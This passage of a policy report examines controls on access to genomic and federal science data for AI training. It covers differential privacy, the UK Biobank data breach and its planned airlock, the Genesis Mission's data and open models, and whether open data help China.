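The noise that differential privacy adds makes a model less accurate. Noise strong enough to hide one participant also tends to hide a mutation that only one or two participants carry, which may be what a researcher on rare diseases is looking for. Relatives in the same dataset are also harder to protect, because the guarantee covers one record and siblings share about half their DNA. For two records together, the bound weakens from ε to 2ε.

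Synthetic data are artificial records that a generative model produces to resemble real ones. Researchers can use them to test software or plan a study before applying for the real data. But the generator, like any other model, can memorize its training data, and the 2022 comparison suggests that researchers cannot rely on getting both privacy and accuracy. They would still have to confirm any medical finding on real patients. Under NIH's notice, a group that trains a generator on controlled-access genomes cannot release the generator, and the artificial records may well also count as derivatives.

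### Closed platforms and the UK Biobank breach

The alternative is to keep both data and models on the custodian's computers and have researchers work there. UK Biobank, which holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers, has tried this on a large scale. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries use it.

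From 2012, approved researchers downloaded UK Biobank's data to their own machines. UK Biobank opened a cloud platform in 2020 and, in mid-2024, made it the only way for nearly all researchers to access the data. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked those files for participants' records.

In April 2026 a researcher, presumably in China, reported by email that someone was offering UK Biobank data on Xianyu, an Alibaba-owned marketplace. UK Biobank found three listings and linked them to approved projects involving Chinese hospitals. At Second Xiangya Hospital, a postgraduate who was not on the project had used a colleague's login. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had got in through a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank believes that the people involved altered the tables before exporting them. It also believes that nobody bought the data, though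 its committee acknowledged that there was little opportunity to verify events independently.

A ban like NIH's would have kept these hospitals out, but it would not stop a student in Boston from borrowing a colleague's password. If the platform did not check outputs, that student could export the records just as easily.

UK Biobank shut the platform and is adding an airlock, a checkpoint that every file must pass before it leaves. Manual checks take too much labor to keep up with demand. In *UKB-RAP* (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, planned a phased reopening from September, with no downloads at first, then manual checks with limited capacity, then automated checks by early 2027. He extended every project by six months. UK Biobank also postponed its next data release to the first half of 2027 (*When will there be any new data releases?*, 2026).

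The September date slipped. According to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Collins wrote on October 22 that an outside security firm had passed the platform. He was still waiting for approval from the British government and the bodies that control national health data. A notice for the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, on December 16, lists news of a "staged reopening".

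An airlock works better for tables than for AI models. A checker can see that a spreadsheet has one row per patient, but cannot read patient records from a model's parameters. The checker would have to try extracting training data from the model, and a failed attempt may only mean that the attack was too weak. It is safer to keep the model on the platform and let outsiders query it, though the ChatGPT experiment shows that queries alone can extract training data.

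Closed platforms limit researchers' choice of tools and leave thousands of projects unable to continue when one system shuts down. Letting users download the data is also expensive. COGR called the cost of NIH's security standard "substantial", particularly for institutions that do not already have a secure computing environment. Downloaded copies are hard to recall. UK Biobank is still trying to get researchers to delete files they downloaded years ago, and NIH would have the same trouble with a model once copies had spread.

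### How UK Biobank treats applicants from China

Before the breach, UK Biobank accepted researchers from any country if they were doing health research in the public interest and neither they, their institution nor their country faced sanctions. About one in five successful applications came from China, which worried intelligence officials in 2025, BMJ Group noted. A member of UK Biobank's participant panel said it would be "petty and discriminatory" to reject applicants solely because of their nationality.

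UK Biobank has since banned the investigators and institutions it held responsible. In *Ban sharing medical data with China, ministers told*, Quinn reported calls for the government to go further, but UK Biobank does not appear to have barred China as a country. UK Biobank is accepting no new applications from anyone and hopes to start again in late 2026. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists the same conditions for existing projects in every country, covering training, annual reports and the deletion of old data.

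Applicants from China may still face closer scrutiny. On July 2, 2026, the British government issued guidance for holders of genomic data that it funds. The guidance, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), covers what they should weigh when someone applies from abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) describes combining secure platforms with controls on international access, which leaves room for judging each application. A hospital in Shanghai cannot get any data from dbGaP, whoever its scientists are, but it may be able to apply to UK Biobank again within months to work on data that it cannot download.

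## Whether opening federal science data for AI training helps China

The NIH and UK Biobank restrictions protect data about people, but most data that American science agencies collect describe other things, such as storms, stars, alloys and crop genomes. The bulk data rule does not cover these data, and since July 2025 the Trump administration has been trying to make more of them usable by AI developers. Chinese developers may benefit too, since they can download anything an agency posts openly.

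### What the federal plans provide

AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the strategy the White House published on July 23, 2025. Two of its proposals would produce more open data. Agencies would give grant applicants credit for datasets they have already released, and would require federally funded researchers to disclose the data their AI models use, unless the data are proprietary or sensitive. For restricted data, the plan proposes secure computing environments at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department. These proposals separate sensitive data from the rest but do not exclude users from any country.

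Congress had already funded part of this work through a law of July 4, 2025. AGORA's summary, *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025), says the law provided $150 million, available until September 30, 2026, to prepare scientific data and build AI models. Scientists would get the models through an "American science cloud". The legal definition of the cloud, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires it to comply with privacy and other laws but does not mention nationality.

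The Energy Department launched its American Science Cloud in October 2025. According to ESnet's *How the Genesis Mission’s American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026), the cloud links data, AI models and supercomputers at 17 national laboratories and 28 research facilities that had required dozens of separate logins. The facilities contributing data include the Joint Genome Institute, which mainly sequences plants and microbes.

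So far, few people can use the American Science Cloud. In May 2026, Childers (2026) told physicists in *Intro to AmSC for HEP* that only the department's own laboratories had access. The cloud has since admitted some outsiders, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* page limits access to teams with both a first-phase research grant from the Genesis Mission and separate approval to use the cloud's AI models. Each team member must also apply for an account and get the project leader's approval, according to the cloud's *Getting Started* instructions.

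President Donald Trump created the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, to speed up science with AI. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls the government's scientific datasets the largest such collection in the world and directs the Energy Department to build a platform for training models on them. Outside collaborators must meet "the highest standards of vetting" and comply with privacy and export-control law. The order excludes no country by name, and it calls on officials to look for opportunities to work with scientists abroad. Darío Gil, the mission's director, has spoken of "a limited number of trusted partners", Decode39 reported. Japan is already a partner, and joint teams will develop laboratories run by AI and robots, according to the Potomac Officers Club.

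Foreign institutions may join but not lead teams funded by the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) advises applicants to show that a foreign partner has skills or resources that no potential American partner has. Individual investigators need not be U.S. citizens or permanent residents. Like NIH's ban, these rules depend more on an institution's location than on a scientist's citizenship.

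By late November 2026, the Genesis Mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Other agencies have promised money and specialized datasets (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). But Gil said in Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (2026) that preparing existing datasets for AI still required "a huge amount of effort". Both houses of Congress had rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office and had not yet passed a fiscal 2027 budget.

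The mission's models may spread much further than its data. In August 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a series of open-weight models for science, whose parameters anyone will be able to download. The department is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the American company Arcee, and does not appear to have released it by early December.

Universities, companies and laboratories can offer training data for these models and propose terms for its use. The Department of Energy's application site (2026) lists five stages of review, including scientific fit and "rights and handling", but none specifically about foreign use. A laboratory in Shanghai that cannot log in to the American Science Cloud could therefore download a model trained partly on unpublished data. By contrast, NIH applies the same restrictions to a generative model as to the genomic data it was trained on.

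### Exploiting Americans or competing with them

People who worry about China's access to American data make two claims. One is that China could use data about Americans against them, such as for blackmail or surveillance. The other is that China could use any good scientific data, personal or not, to build better AI models and stronger industries.

Executive Order 14117 and the bulk data rule rest mainly on the first claim. Both claims apply to human genomes, but only the second applies to measurements of wheat, magnets or hurricanes.

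Evidence that foreign access to personal data is dangerous does little to show that opening science data would help China. The sale of phone locations from a German air base, for example, has no bearing on whether China would gain from a database of alloys. Someone who wants to restrict the alloy database has to show that China would gain more from it than the United States would, and that China could not get similar data elsewhere. A restriction on personal data can be justified even if China gains no commercial advantage, because the people in the dataset may be harmed.

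### The case for openness and the case for limits

Microsoft called on the government in 2025 to open more of its data to AI developers. The company would gain a lot because it has the computing power to use the data. Universities and small companies, which a closed system is most likely to leave out, would gain too. At present, an American graduate student whose team has no Genesis grant has no more access to the American Science Cloud than a student in Beijing.

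In a 2013 paper, the economist Heidi Williams found that the company Celera's restrictions on its human gene data reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent. She compared genes that Celera sequenced first, and for a time protected with contracts, with genes that the public Human Genome Project had already released. Celera's contracts restricted Americans as well as foreigners, so a ban on Chinese users alone should harm the United States less. A system that requires every user to apply for access would be closer to the Celera case.

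Federal policy on basic research has favored openness since the Cold War. President Ronald Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires controlling federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government is supposed to classify it. Otherwise, an agency may restrict it only as a statute provides.

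Under the directive, an agency that wanted to withhold an unclassified crop database merely because Chinese companies might find it useful would have to classify the database or identify a law that allows the restriction. But the directive is a presidential policy that any president can replace, and it does not require scientists to publish their raw data. Reagan's officials also wrote it when the product of research was usually a paper. A model can learn from millions of records, more than anyone could read, so a dataset may now be worth far more to a competitor than the paper that describes it.

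The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended in April 2025 that Congress review existing policies, and add new powers if necessary, to keep China from obtaining bulk and sensitive biological data from the United States. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, has introduced a bill that also supports limits.

The commission still wanted researchers to have access to biological data, so it also proposed a "Web of Biological Data", a single point of entry through which they could find good data for AI. It reasoned that biological data had become a strategic resource, which the United States should collect faster and guard better. The AI Action Plan likewise describes high-quality data as a "national strategic asset" and warns that adversaries have "raced ahead" in collecting it. If China has done so, it needs American data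 less than supporters of limits assume, though an unusual dataset could still fill a gap in its own data.

### Who gains from data that both sides hold

No study appears to have measured how much federal science data have improved Chinese AI models or industries. Chinese scientists have published many papers using NIH's cancer statistics, but these do not show whether China gained an advantage. A few cases give some idea of what happens when both countries have the same data.

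Weather forecasting is the best example of Chinese and Western companies training AI on the same open data. In July 2023 the Chinese company Huawei published Pangu-Weather, an AI model trained on 39 years of global weather records from ERA5, an open European dataset that draws partly on American satellites. The model beat the leading conventional forecasting system on the measures Huawei tested. Four months later Google DeepMind published GraphCast, trained on the same 39 years of records, and reported that it outperformed Pangu-Weather on 99.2 percent of the 252 measures DeepMind could compare.

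Huawei clearly gained from open data, but DeepMind gained at least as much, and forecasters everywhere received two models they could test and improve. Weather is a favorable case for openness, though, because a better forecast in China doesn't hurt Americans, while a better Chinese battery or cancer drug might.

Protein research comes closer to that kind of competition. The Potomac Officers Club reports that Gil describes success for the Genesis Mission by pointing to AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, an open archive that scientists started at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1971. Chinese laboratories had been able to download the same archive for decades, yet a Google company in London made the breakthrough, evidently because skill and computing power mattered more than access.

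Once the method was known, however, the open archive helped others catch up. Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 and initially withheld its code. Within a year ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had released Protenix, an open reproduction trained largely on the same public protein structures. A lead from talent and computing power may therefore be short when the training data are open. American companies could also use Protenix commercially for free, so the United States got some of the benefit back.

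Landsat, the American satellite program whose images have been free since 2008, is one of the few open data programs whose value has been estimated in dollars. Using a survey of what users would be willing to pay, the US Geological Survey estimated that Landsat images were worth $3.45 billion to users in 2017, of which about $2.06 billion, or 60 percent, went to users in the United States. The estimate does not measure the images' value for AI training, and a 60 percent share might not reassure someone who thinks a small gain for China's military outweighs a large one for American farmers.

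These cases suggest that open data help China somewhat but often help the United States more. The cases are too few and too different to support that conclusion for every field.

### Substitutes and existing copies

Restricting a dataset achieves little if China has similar data of its own. For studies linking genes to disease, China has the China Kadoorie Biobank, run by Oxford University and Chinese partners, which recruited more than 500,000 Chinese adults between 2004 and 2008. Chinese genomes cannot fully replace American ones, however, because some variants are common in one population and rare in another. Physics is the same in both countries, and China runs its own large fusion experiment in Hefei, so American fusion data would save it some time on measurements it could eventually make itself.

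Copies already held abroad are a bigger obstacle to restricting access. NIH's GenBank exchanges its contents daily with archives in Britain and Japan, and the Protein Data Bank has partners in Europe and Asia that distribute the same structures. If the US government closed its own sites, a laboratory in Shanghai could still download the files from Britain, and probably has many of them already. American users would lose a convenient source.

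Restricting data after release can still work when the data go out of date. Last year's satellite images are of limited use for estimating this year's harvest, so a country that loses access to new images is soon worse off. Protein structures do not go out of date, so the most important decision for such data is whether to release them at all. Agencies have to make that decision before anyone has trained a model on the data and learned how useful they are.

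Agencies have good reason to look hardest at large new datasets that would be expensive to reproduce. Ten years of unpublished measurements from a unique instrument could give China data it lacks, unlike another copy of a genome that is already public in GenBank.

### Buying data and copying models

Chinese AI laboratories can also buy the training data they need from commercial suppliers, including problems and worked solutions that experts write to order. The bulk data rule would not normally cover such a sale, because material such as chemistry problems is not personal data.

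Purchased data of this kind may be more useful to a model's developer than a government archive. The Department of Energy is asking for datasets for the later stages of training its own science models, but also for expert demonstrations, practice tasks and scoring guides, which someone has to make for the purpose. A commercial supplier can tailor these to a Chinese model's weaknesses, whereas a federal archive contains only what an agency measured.

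Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse.

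Distillation transfers skills such as coding and reasoning from a stronger model, but it is a poor way to obtain measurements that were not in that model's training data. A Chinese laboratory that wants a better general assistant would probably gain more from distillation than from federal science data, while one that wants to discover new alloys might need the data. Closing federal archives would therefore do little to slow China's general-purpose models.

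### Reciprocity

Some of the frustration in Washington arises because China does not share its own data as freely. A 2019 regulation barred foreign organizations from collecting human genetic material in China themselves and required them to have a Chinese partner to study it. Detailed rules in 2023 required a security review before anyone gave foreigners genome sequences from more than 500 people. China's latest rules on genetic resources date from November 2026.

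China has also restricted other information. In April 2023 CNKI, its main academic database, cut off foreign subscribers from many dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Chinese scientists could still download data from GenBank.

Reciprocity is a reasonable argument for restricting access to human genomes, where both governments now treat foreign access as a security matter. But it looks like a weak way to change China's behavior. China justifies its genetic rules partly on security grounds, so an American ban may confirm its officials' view that such data are dangerous to share. The United States could offer access in return for access to Chinese data, but NIH's ban contains no such offer.

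If the United States matched China's restrictions, Americans could also lose access to data that Chinese scientists now release. On January 11, 2020, a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai posted the genome of the new coronavirus online without official permission. Within two days, NIH and the American company Moderna had settled on the sequence for their vaccine.

### Restricting data by risk

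Another approach is to ask what harm a dataset could do and restrict only the dangerous part. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues proposed such a framework for biological data in 2026. It sorts data into levels, like laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter controls on data more likely to give an AI model dangerous abilities. Most data would stay open. The tightest controls would cover a small amount of information about hazardous pathogens, which legitimate researchers could still apply to use.

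A terrorist group or a careless laboratory could be anywhere, so controls based on how dangerous the data is fit this threat better than a ban based on the user's location, like NIH's. The Genesis Mission will eventually face the same problem. LawAI, a legal research group, called the order that created the mission a timely opportunity to modernize oversight of research that people could use for harm as well as good.

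The main practical objection is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which data will make a model dangerous. Records that look harmless separately may be hazardous when a model trains on them together. If reviewers restrict anything doubtful, they will slow the people who develop vaccines and track outbreaks.

Withholding data also works badly once other copies are public. When the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, trained its genome model Evo 2, it left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further. A tiered system is more likely to work for data that scientists have not yet produced or released, so funders would have to assign a tier at the start of a project.

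The framework also does not address economic competition. Nearly all the data that might help a Chinese company design a drug or a crop would stay open, because they pose little danger. People who favor limits on economic grounds would need a second test, based on how much a dataset would help China and whether China could get it elsewhere. That test would be much harder to apply than one for dangerous pathogens, because almost any good scientific data might help a competitor and agencies have little evidence about how much.
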